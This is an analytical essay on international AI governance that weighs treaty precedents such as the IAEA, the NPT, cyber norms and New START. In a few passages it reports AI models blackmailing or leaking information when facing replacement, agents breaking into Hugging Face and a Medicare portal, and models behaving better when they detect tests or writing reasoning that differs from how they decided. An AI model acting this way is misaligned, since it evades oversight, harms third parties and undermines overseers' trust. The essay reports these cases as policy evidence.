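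Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders endorsed the statement. They included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Anthony Albanese of Australia also signed. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, gives 20 countries and the European Union at launch, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries and the European Commission a day later.

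The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test their models before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

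Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. The Call's wording commits the signatories to less than an IAEA-style body. In the table, setting standards belongs to the regulatory model, verification to the enforcement model and convening states to the emergency model. "Enable verification" need not mean that the institution would employ inspectors. The Call is also non-binding and specifies no thresholds. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, nevertheless welcomed it and urged states to explore the institution.

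Singapore went further towards a treaty. On 27 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". The Irish Times reports that he also suggested an institution to set common technical standards for AI, as existing bodies do in other fields. His proposal resembles the one Villalobos and Maas examine, but he offered it as an option to consider and presented no text.

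The United States and China, which lead AI development, did not sign the Call at launch. Neither did Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. Their reasons differed. The United States opposes global governance of AI outright, while China's ambassador told the Security Council that month that he wanted a global framework based on consensus. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for stronger controls in the same week, although France had not signed. The Call remained open to further signatures, but it launched without the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues regard as indispensable.

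Campaigners who share the signatories' worries also had doubts about the method. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thought the European Union and the United States could act right away by enforcing existing law, including laws against hacking. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wanted every country to introduce licensing and liability for AI companies immediately. Governments could do all this while negotiating, so these are objections more to waiting for a treaty than to having one.

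### Borrowing the institution without the bargain

Copying an institution is easier than recreating the bargain that led states to accept it. *International AI Institutions* reports the criticism that an agency like the IAEA depends on supporting treaties and specific incentives to take part. The NPT requires IAEA inspections, but it also promises states access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agency with similar powers would need to offer states something in return.

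Stafford and Trager have suggested a comparable trade. A country with a clear lead in AI could share the technology, or the wealth it produces, with countries too far behind to win a race, and those countries would agree not to run one. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". The trade could plausibly work for Kenya or Kazakhstan, and the signatories of the Call asked for wider access to scientific expertise and to trusted means of evaluating models.

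That bargain does not work for China, which is not hopelessly behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft therefore depends on another bargain, in which the United States and China both stop because each fears superintelligence more than it fears the other.

The draft's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each holding a veto. The authors say it emulates the NPT's Board of Governors, but that board belongs to the IAEA and has 35 member states. Every other country would accept intrusive rules that two governments controlled. The Tribune was already complaining of a "duopoly" when Washington and Beijing had agreed on little more than a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

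Those who would borrow single functions reply that this requires no grand bargain. *International AI Institutions* suggests that designers could combine the best features of several models instead of copying one whole. It cites Stewart, who thinks the IAEA's safeguards are a poor guide for AI but sees more promise in its advisory missions, which assess how ready a country is to regulate a nuclear programme. Governments invite these missions, so they give up very little. States have already borrowed one function by setting up a UN scientific panel on AI, without first agreeing on a treaty to restrain AI. The panel published a brief on the loss of human control on the day the Call was launched.

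This reply is convincing for functions that require little sacrifice from the leading AI states. It is less convincing for incident reporting, which seems to require little but depends on which states join. A notification convention without the United States would have done nothing about the Medicare breach. The reply fails for limits on training, because neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back its own companies unless the other does the same. Borrowing single functions could therefore produce useful institutions fairly soon while largely preserving the race between the two countries, which Scher and colleagues most want to stop.

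## The view that advanced AI has no usable precedent

"AI is unprecedented" can mean that the problem is new or that the legal response has to be new. People often conflate these claims, but the first does not imply the second. The atomic bomb, for example, was a new kind of danger, and states responded with treaties and an inspection agency.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the problem is new but calls for a familiar response. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he wrote that the international security system assumes that humans control the most dangerous weapons. Superintelligence would break that assumption, in his view, because it would pursue its own objectives. Yet he wants an international ban with a "trust but verify" regime similar to the one for nuclear weapons, backed by export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He considers this "well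 within the reach of existing tools of statecraft". Scher and colleagues share his fear and propose a draft treaty based largely on earlier ones.

Anyone who thinks past practice is no use therefore has to show that AI removes something treaties need to work. The strongest candidates are human control over dangerous technology, the fear of retaliation, and the human work of making and applying law. Some writers point instead to the speed of AI progress, how easily software can be copied compared with uranium, or corporate power. *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Figueroa, 2025) argues that international law tends to overlook corporate power.

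### The argument from AI agency

1. A treaty on weapons works through people. A state makes a promise, gives its officials orders to match, and can punish those who disobey.
2. An advanced AI agent may act on its own objectives, and its developers cannot reliably make it follow orders.
3. A state cannot credibly promise how something it does not control will behave.

Conclusion: treaties of the familiar kind cannot govern advanced AI.

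Some evidence supports the second premise. Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders, when they faced replacement or a change of goal. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. None of this proves that an agent has lasting aims of its own, since the Medicare agent was still looking for the statistics it had been sent to find, but a government would find it hard to vouch for such a system.

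The first premise is weaker than it looks, because states have never fully controlled the people who act for them. In 1880 the authorities in the Mexican town of Angangueo sent soldiers to protect three Americans from a mob. The soldiers joined the attack, and all three Americans died. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1926, reasoning that soldiers who kill or loot are always breaking some order, so a state that could plead disobedience would never be liable for such acts. The International Law Commission later wrote the same principle into its articles on state responsibility.

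Lawyers disagree about whether those articles cover software. Under the Commission's commentary, an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group", and some lawyers conclude that an AI agent cannot act for a state under current law. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that "some" requires little, and that a government would usually satisfy it by deploying and instructing the agent. They add that a state can cut off an agent's computing power at any moment, which gives it more direct control than it has over a militia it funds. They recognise that it is awkward to describe an agent as both lawless and under a state's effective control.

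Holding a state responsible settles who must answer for the damage, but that would help little if an AI system could overpower governments. A better answer is that treaties can restrict the earlier human decision to develop the technology. Nobody can command a pathogen after its release, so the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Miotti's proposed ban works in the same way. The argument from agency is therefore a good reason to doubt treaties that regulate only how states use very advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt treaties on whether anyone may build it. The precedent is still imperfect, because a pathogen cannot read a treaty and plan around it, and no known treaty has had to deal with a non-human thing that could.

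Obedient agents could cause trouble too. Maas and Olasunkanmi use the word "henchmen" for agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to the law. Unlike a human official, such an agent would have no conscience or career to consider, and little reason to report lawbreaking to a journalist. They also cite experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated tasks to machines, and machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. If a henchman broke a treaty without being told to, other countries would probably assume that its government had ordered it.

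States have had deniable helpers before. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the rebels' own abuses because the evidence did not show that it had controlled the operations involved. The law handled that case poorly from the victims' point of view. States have also banned a whole class of helper, as when European powers agreed in 1856 to abolish privateering, in which private ships seized enemy merchant vessels under a government licence.

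### The argument from lost reciprocity

1. States keep treaties partly because they fear what the other parties will do if they stop.
2. A country with a decisive lead in AI might have nothing to fear from anyone.
3. Other countries can foresee this when they decide whether to sign.

On this view, the leading country's promises about what it will do after pulling far ahead are worth little, so other countries will not give up much in exchange for them.

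The blog post *Law-Following AI 3* applies this worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Countries may want to agree before AGI arrives on how each will behave afterwards, but AI agents willing to break the law would make such commitments harder to believe. This problem is especially serious for the trade that Stafford and Trager suggest, because a country that gave up the race would have even less power later to demand its share of the benefits.

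The best counterexample is probably the Panama Canal. In 1977 the United States promised to hand the canal over to Panama, and it did so on the last day of 1999. By then it was the only superpower and had invaded Panama ten years earlier, so it can hardly have feared Panamanian retaliation. By contrast, the United States broke the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, which reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. It took the land in 1877, after prospectors found gold there, and the Supreme Court did not uphold an award of compensation until 1980, 103 years later.

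A large gap in power makes broken promises more likely but not certain. In 1999 the United States also had strong reasons to care about its reputation, because it wanted other countries to keep trading with it, hosting its bases and signing its treaties. The second premise assumes a lead so large that a country would no longer need such cooperation. No country has ever had such a lead, so there is no historical case against which to test the strongest form of the argument.

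It is also unclear whether anyone will get that far ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States has a short lead over China. That lead would be decisive only if AI progress became extremely fast. Until then, the argument is mainly a reason to negotiate early, while each side can still hurt the other by walking away.

### Legal disruption

Past treaties are a useful guide only if states continue to make, interpret and enforce law in roughly the way they do now. AI might take over much of this work, or governments might replace some legal rules with technical controls. On this view, if either happened on a large scale, treaty practice would have changed too much for its history to help.

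The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has studied this possibility for several years. *International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas, 2019) describes a long history in which technology has driven, shaped and sometimes destroyed international law. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) develops a general model called "legal disruption".

The model starts with a "disruptive moment", when people in the legal system come to see a new technology as a legal problem. A new invention can lead to that moment, but so can a new use of an existing technology. People may take years to notice a use, or they may hold back from a known one because it seems wrong or dangerous. Liu and colleagues give the example of connecting AI to America's nuclear forces, a proposal that serious misgivings were holding back when they wrote. If a government overcame those misgivings, a legal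 problem could arise suddenly, with no new invention to alert regulators.

The legal system can then develop, as lawmakers adapt old rules or add new ones. Other means of controlling behaviour can also displace part of it, and part of it can be destroyed when rules stop working and nothing adequate replaces them. Drones could have all three effects at once, since they create a need for new rules on liability and no-fly zones, give the police a new way to watch people, and help gangs smuggle drugs past existing controls.

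Only displacement and destruction would be a real break with past practice, because states have developed the law to fit new technology for as long as they have made treaties. Liu and colleagues mention that states banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers in anticipation. They also list proposals that look odd today, such as a "Centre of the Earth" treaty in the 1960s and the regulation of weather control in the 1970s.

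*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) describes how displacement could happen at the international level. States could automate the drafting of rules and the settling of disputes, or monitoring and enforcement. They could also build controls into technology that make some forbidden actions impossible, leaving less for the law to do.

This research does more to classify possible changes than to estimate their likelihood. Treaty practice has also absorbed new technology before. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences was an ordinary treaty, even though it relied on satellites and other remote sensors to check compliance. But satellites only supplied information to officials, who decided whether the other side had cheated. The argument that advanced AI has no usable precedent is stronger if machines start making such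 decisions.

### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi have the clearest proposal for letting AI agents follow treaties. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions except where this would breach a particular treaty that the government had accepted. The idea adapts "law-following AI", which O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) proposed for domestic law. O'Keefe and colleagues think models can now reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to write each rule into the software by hand, which legal scholars used to think necessary.

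O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so a law-following AI currently has no legal duties to follow. Maas and Olasunkanmi avoid this problem by leaving all the legal duties with states. The agent would treat the treaty text as a technical constraint, similar to the written principles that AI companies already train models to follow.

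Suppose two countries agree that their AI agents will not disrupt each other's power grids. One government then asks an agent how losing a major substation would affect the other country's grid. Under Maas and Olasunkanmi's outline, the agent would reason roughly as follows.

1. It checks whether the task raises a treaty issue. Studying public maps looks lawful, but probing the grid's control systems might not be.
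2. It finds the relevant clause and works out what "disrupt" could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other rules of international law or rulings by the treaty's tribunal, and then rank the possible interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely the probing is to breach the treaty and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses to probe and may suggest working from the public maps instead.

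Doing this before every action would take a lot of effort. Agents could reduce this by using rules of thumb for routine work, reusing earlier reasoning or consulting a specialised legal agent.

The treaty could look ordinary, but negotiators could also make it far longer than people would tolerate, since an AI agent can search a huge text quickly. A longer treaty could have separate rules for individual military bases or submarine cables, and clauses that take effect only if a certain technology appears. But long treaties are still hard to negotiate, and more text gives the parties more to argue about.

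By default, AI agents would interpret a treaty under the Vienna Convention's rules. These start with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. An agent might struggle to find reliable evidence of that later practice, and a hostile state could plant false evidence online. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite 2025 studies of Pravda, a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time.

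The parties could instead write their own rules of interpretation, have agents consult only authenticated records and set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases. There are good precedents for such a tribunal, including the one that interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It would also leave the final say to people, which seems wise given AI's record in legal work. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, the scores ranged from average to nearly perfect, but judges found the legal analysis lacking. Newer models may well do better.

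A harder problem is that governments' lawyers often choose a defensible interpretation that suits their side rather than the best one. If governments wanted AI agents to do the same, two agents could interpret the same clause differently and both claim to be following the treaty.

The main attraction is credibility. A government that signs an ordinary treaty can order its officials to break it the next day. If its AI agents would refuse such an order, the other parties would have less need to trust the government's intentions or inspect its secret instructions. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope states would then accept agreements they now reject as too intrusive. They also suggest that promises to share the benefits of AI could become nearly irrevocable, which would directly answer the argument from lost reciprocity.

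That answer works only if the leading country cannot replace its agents. A government that no longer feared retaliation could retrain them, or run unrestricted ones in a hidden data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that the parties would need ways to verify which models each government was running, and to keep successive versions faithful to the treaty. The parties would then have to trust a government's software instead of its orders, which might be easier, though nobody has shown that it is.

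Treaty-following AI is also a poor answer to the strongest form of the argument from agency. A developer who cannot make an agent obey its owner has little chance of making it obey a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss evidence that models sometimes behave better when they detect a test, and that the reasoning they write down can differ from how they reached an answer. A more capable agent might justify a breach so skilfully that human lawyers could not spot the flaw. Several agents could also divide a forbidden operation so that each one's share looked lawful. They conclude that today's agents are probably too unreliable to be used this way.

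The proposal is better suited to the problem of henchmen, where an agent is controllable but its government has not told it to respect the law. Even then, it mainly covers agents that governments deploy. It would not have covered OpenAI's Medicare agent unless the treaty had also required the United States to impose the same constraints on private companies.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe their plan as perhaps the latest step in a long history of technology changing how states make and enforce agreements, rather than a radical break. Satellite navigation may be the closest precedent. Many civilian receivers stop working at speeds and altitudes typical of a missile, because governments restrict exports of receivers that can operate in those conditions. But a receiver only has to compare its speed and altitude with fixed numbers. A treaty-following agent would have to decide what a treaty means,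 a task that no earlier treaty is known to have left to a machine.

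## The view that treaty-making was changing before AI

States were making fewer treaties long before anyone proposed letting software interpret them. On this view, voluntary AI declarations look typical of what governments have done since about 2000. They look like a break only when compared with the 1990s, when governments founded the World Trade Organization, signed the climate convention and agreed to set up the International Criminal Court. The claim is mainly about the form agreements take, so it could be right even if AI breaks with past practice in other ways.

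Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) make the case most fully in *When Structures Become Shackles*. They drew on a two-year project with more than 40 scholars and 30 case studies, and concluded that formal international law was stagnating in quantity and quality.

### Counting treaties

Pauwelyn and colleagues counted the multilateral treaties that states deposited with the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official copies of many treaties. Their main count covers only new treaties, and a second adds protocols, amendments and annexes.

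| Period | New treaties | All entries, including protocols and amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 36 | not given |
| 1960s | 35 | 57 |
| 1970s | 36 | 102 |
| 1980s | 34 | 99 |
| 1990s | 37 | 109 |
| 2000s | 20 | 77 |

One count found only nine new treaties between 2005 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013. Other records mostly show a decline too. The US Senate received 210 treaties in the 1990s and 136 in the 2000s. In the Dutch government's database, however, entries for multilateral treaties fell only from 619 to 587.

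The decline seems real, but the main count makes it look steeper than it was. The main count of new treaties fell by 46% between the 1990s and the 2000s, while the broader count fell by 29%. The main count leaves out the Kyoto Protocol, for example, because it belongs to the climate convention. It would also leave out the first enforceable rules on AI if states put them in a protocol to a framework convention. Neither count includes treaties that states deposit elsewhere, such as a 2012 agreement on the safety of fishing vessels. The count of zero for 2013 also did not hold for the whole year. Pauwelyn and colleagues mention the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted that April, and states adopted a convention on mercury in October.

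A later article, *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021), greatly overstates the fall. It reports that states had deposited fewer than two multilateral treaties a year since 2000, compared with at least 34 in every year of the previous five decades. But in the 2014 count, 34 is the lowest total for any whole decade between 1950 and 2000, not for a single year. The rate before 2000 was about 3.6 a year, so the fall was closer to 50% than to the 95% implied by the article's figures.

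*An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014) reports that the United States joined a record 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and only 62 in the 2000s. Part of that fall could be the end of an unusually busy decade. This does not explain the drop in new treaties worldwide, because the global total for the 1990s was barely higher than the totals for earlier decades.

Figures for the 2010s are less complete. The UN Treaty Collection's *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026) lists treaties by subject. Its first ten chapters, which include human rights, health and trade, contain seven new treaties from the 1990s, six from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. This sample probably overstates the decline, since several of the best-known treaties of the 2010s, including the Paris Agreement on climate change, are in later chapters.

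Fewer treaties do not necessarily mean that states are abandoning international cooperation. The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024) notes that the UN Human Rights Council passed a record number of resolutions in 2023, even as human rights protections worsened in nearly every region.

### Why states turned to other instruments

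Pauwelyn and colleagues offer several explanations for the change in treaty-making. One is that treaties already cover most major subjects, and replacing a treaty is harder than making the first one. Another is that governments have come to prefer lighter instruments. Germany, for example, tells its ministries to check, before they negotiate a treaty, whether an understanding short of one would do. Two others are that regulators, central banks and companies now work directly with their counterparts abroad, and that technical rules need frequent correction.

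Much of this work continues as what they call informal international lawmaking, which may take place outside traditional international organisations, involve people other than diplomats or produce something other than a treaty. Their examples include the G20, the Kimberley scheme on conflict diamonds and the engineering task force that sets internet standards. Even treaty bodies do much of their work this way. The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention is binding, but its parties carry it out largely through non-binding guidelines.

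Kravik, who worked at the Norwegian foreign ministry, thinks saturation is a smaller part of the explanation. Many states still want new treaties and keep trying to negotiate them. In his view, the main obstacle is that the great powers cannot agree on new binding rules, partly because power is shifting away from the United States and its allies.

These explanations lead to opposite forecasts for AI. If saturation is the problem, AI should be a relatively easy subject for treaties because few cover it. Pauwelyn and colleagues observed that recent breakthroughs had come only in areas without a treaty framework. But AI is about as hard a subject as states could choose if the problem is great-power rivalry.

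### Cyber security before AI

The case of cyber security tests the two explanations and favours Kravik. When states began discussing it at the UN in 1998, no treaty covered how governments should behave in cyberspace, and they still have not agreed on one.

From 2004, small groups of government experts met in six rounds. The 2015 group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under one, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. This is close to the duty of due diligence, but it is not a legal obligation. Under another, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure.

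The next group met in 2016 and 2017 and ended without a report because its members could not agree on how to discuss self-defence and the law of war. Cuba's expert objected that the text would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert replied, in effect, that governments unwilling to affirm these rules wanted no limits on what they did there.

The dispute then split the forum in two. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 7 Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two concurrent processes between 2018 and 2021, each with its own General Assembly resolution. The United States sponsored another expert group, while Russia sponsored a working group open to every member state. Kravik reports that Russia, with support from Iran and Syria, used the working group to call for a new convention. Western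 governments preferred to clarify the existing rules.

Both processes produced agreed reports in 2021, and a second working group continued until 2025. RUSI's *UN Norms* explains that this group's final report reaffirmed the eleven norms and the application of international law to cyberspace. States adopted the report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the agreement on a permanent UN mechanism among its major outcomes. The mechanism held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

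Governments can negotiate through this mechanism, but it cannot impose duties on anyone. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that works on digital policy and human rights, describes five-year cycles of meetings, each ending in a review conference, and asks what governments gave up to reach consensus. Governments took 28 years to get from the first UN discussions to a permanent forum.

Several parts of this history recur in AI diplomacy. States find it easier to agree that existing law applies than on what it requires, and most of their agreements on AI since 2023 have been non-binding. The United States again resists new global rules while a rival calls for a global framework, though that rival is now China more than Russia. In both fields, companies own most of the technology, but governments make the decisions at the UN.

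The cyber talks also differ from AI talks in important ways. They were about how governments should use existing tools, whereas some AI proposals would stop companies from building a system at all. Anyone with skilled programmers can write malicious code, but training an advanced model takes chips that a few countries can withhold. An agreement between the United States and China would also cover most of the leading AI developers, while no two governments could cover most of the groups that launch cyberattacks. The cyber record is therefore a good guide to how AI talks at the UN may go, but a poorer guide to what the United States and China could agree on outside it.

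### What an informal agreement can and cannot do

Suppose two governments agree to warn each other within 48 hours if an AI agent escapes from a test. If they write this as a non-binding memorandum, their officials could finish it in weeks, attach a list of company contacts, and later cut the deadline to 24 hours by exchanging emails. A treaty could allow some of this only if its negotiators had planned for it.

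Suppose one government conceals an escape. The other can complain publicly or stop sending its own warnings, but it cannot claim that breaking the memorandum violated international law, or seek compensation on that basis. It cannot take countermeasures either, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are permitted in response to another state's breach. The first government could also abandon the memorandum immediately, without the twelve months' notice that many treaties require.

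A binding agreement has advantages even when no court is likely to hear a dispute over it. Hathaway points out in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that breaking one may damage a state's reputation and bring reciprocal penalties. Negotiators may also choose a binding agreement so that domestic courts will enforce it, or to show that their government is serious.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because informal rules can carry powerful sanctions. Pauwelyn and colleagues describe the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Its recommendations are non-binding, but a country must write them into its own law to become a member, and the task force blacklists countries that do not cooperate. The UN Convention against Corruption is binding but has no such enforcement mechanism. The task force also revised its recommendations three times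 between 1990 and 2014.

Governments could imitate this for AI by making access to advanced chips depend on following agreed safety standards. The certification scheme that Trager and others propose would apply similar pressure. But the task force also blacklists non-members, so a country can be penalized under rules it had no part in writing. An informal arrangement can therefore be unfair, and even involuntary in practice. Pauwelyn and colleagues accept that informal bodies need to answer to the people they affect.

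Informal bodies can give companies and campaigners a larger role. At the 2010 meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion body, 24% of participants came from governments, 23% from the private sector and 21% from civil society. Pauwelyn and colleagues think broad agreement among such groups can be more legitimate than the consent of states alone, since two unelected leaders can make a valid treaty after five minutes in a back room. This criticism of treaties is fair, but the forum produces no binding decisions, and AI companies might be less welcome as equals in a body that could halt their training runs.

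Secrecy is a more practical concern. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, find that nonbinding agreements increasingly overshadow binding ones in American practice. The executive branch traditionally did not monitor nonbinding agreements centrally or report them systematically to Congress, and Bradley and colleagues say that recent legislation only partly fixes this. A president could therefore make an important promise about AI without legislators learning of it until late, if at all.

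Some lawyers also fear that relying too much on non-binding instruments will weaken respect for international law in general, according to *Collective decision making in international governance*. It is unsettled how far these agreements have indirect legal effects, and the International Law Commission left that question for a later report.

For AI, the choice between a treaty and a non-binding agreement probably depends on what a government would gain by cheating. A non-binding agreement seems adequate for sharing test methods, since each side benefits from taking part. It is much less suitable for a limit on training, where a government that secretly broke the limit could gain a decisive advantage. A treaty would make a breach clearer and more damaging to admit, though it would not remove the temptation to cheat.

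### Treaties that states still make

States still make formal treaties. They adopted an agreement on biodiversity in the high seas on 19 June 2023, and the UN Treaty Collection gives 17 January 2026 as its date of entry into force. During the preparatory talks, the United States, Russia and Japan had favoured wording that left room for a non-binding outcome, but the final agreement is binding.

Kravik explains why the law of the sea is different. Smaller states control vast areas of ocean, so a treaty among them matters even if larger states stay out. The law also gives states rights as well as restrictions, and negotiators have avoided forums where one objector can block agreement. Most states have no comparable leverage over AI. The Netherlands is an exception, because the machines that print the most advanced chips are made there, but there are only a handful of such suppliers, far fewer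 than a majority of the world's coastal states.

The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States had withdrawn from the talks. They postponed the hardest issue, sharing pathogen samples and the resulting benefits, to an annex that they must adopt before any state can sign. As of 30 April 2026, the health chapter of the UN Treaty Collection did not list the agreement.

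The most surprising result was on cybercrime. In 2019 the General Assembly approved negotiations by only 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, and Kravik thought it highly unlikely that many states beyond the supporters would take part. But the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, and more than sixty states, including several European ones, signed it in Hanoi the following October. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force and was still far short of that at the end of 2025. The convention deals with criminals and police cooperation, so it does not resolve the dispute over governments' own cyber operations.

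These three treaties are evidence that states have not given up on binding law. They are weaker evidence that a treaty could restrain the leading AI powers, since the United States had ratified none of them by the end of 2025.

A 2018 fishing agreement may be a better precedent. The United States, Russia, China and others signed a binding moratorium on unregulated commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean before such fishing had begun. Five coastal states had first issued a non-binding declaration and then invited other fishing powers to negotiate. Supporters of an AI treaty hope today's declarations will follow roughly the same path, but ice still covered most of those Arctic waters and no country had to withdraw a fishing fleet.

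## Whether the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

The parties to the Arctic moratorium gave up very little. Nuclear arms control is the main case in which rival great powers accepted binding limits on weapons they already had and valued, so advocates of an AI treaty often cite it. But nuclear history includes failed plans, unequal bargains and expired treaties as well as successes, so the lesson for AI depends heavily on which episode one picks.

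### From the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to study how to control the technology. That March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation, rather than immediate punishment, to get countries to comply.

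Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the commission on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. His plan would also have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan to ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls later.

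*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure of these talks "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control. Negotiations had effectively failed by the end of that year. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers the remaining talks up to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

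The next American proposal asked for much less. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology through an international agency, which states founded in 1957 as the IAEA. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that he also wanted to make nuclear technology seem legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from the bomb and shape the new world order. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) judges that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced many of the controls that later slowed it.

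President Kennedy predicted in the early 1960s that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China became the fifth country to test one in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union found that they both wanted to prevent further spread. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had already tested a weapon could keep their arsenals but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other country that joined agreed not to build nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

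Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five have not kept their side of this bargain. Still, nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than Kennedy feared. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

The United States and the Soviet Union also limited their own weapons, starting with the SALT I agreements of 1972. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START I followed in 1991. The last of the series, the 2010 New START treaty, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

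New START had weakened well before it expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Before the treaty expired, Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

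China refuses to join a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The United States and Russia still have far more, with roughly 4,000 each according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue under way between Moscow and Washington.

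On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) notes that they also did not agree on a successor to New START. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty on missiles. Symbolic declarations can therefore lead to treaties, but in 1985 the two governments were already negotiating about weapons.

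Washington and Moscow had no legally binding limits on their long-range missiles for about seventeen years of the nuclear era's treaty period. SALT I's limits lapsed in 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and START I took effect only in 1994. News reports left out this gap when they described February 2026, when New START ended, as the end of more than fifty years of binding limits. For much of the gap, the two governments stayed roughly within limits that did not legally bind them, which is mildly encouraging for an informal agreement on AI between the United States and China. The end of New START is less encouraging, because it shows how a deal between two leading countries can break down when a third catches up.

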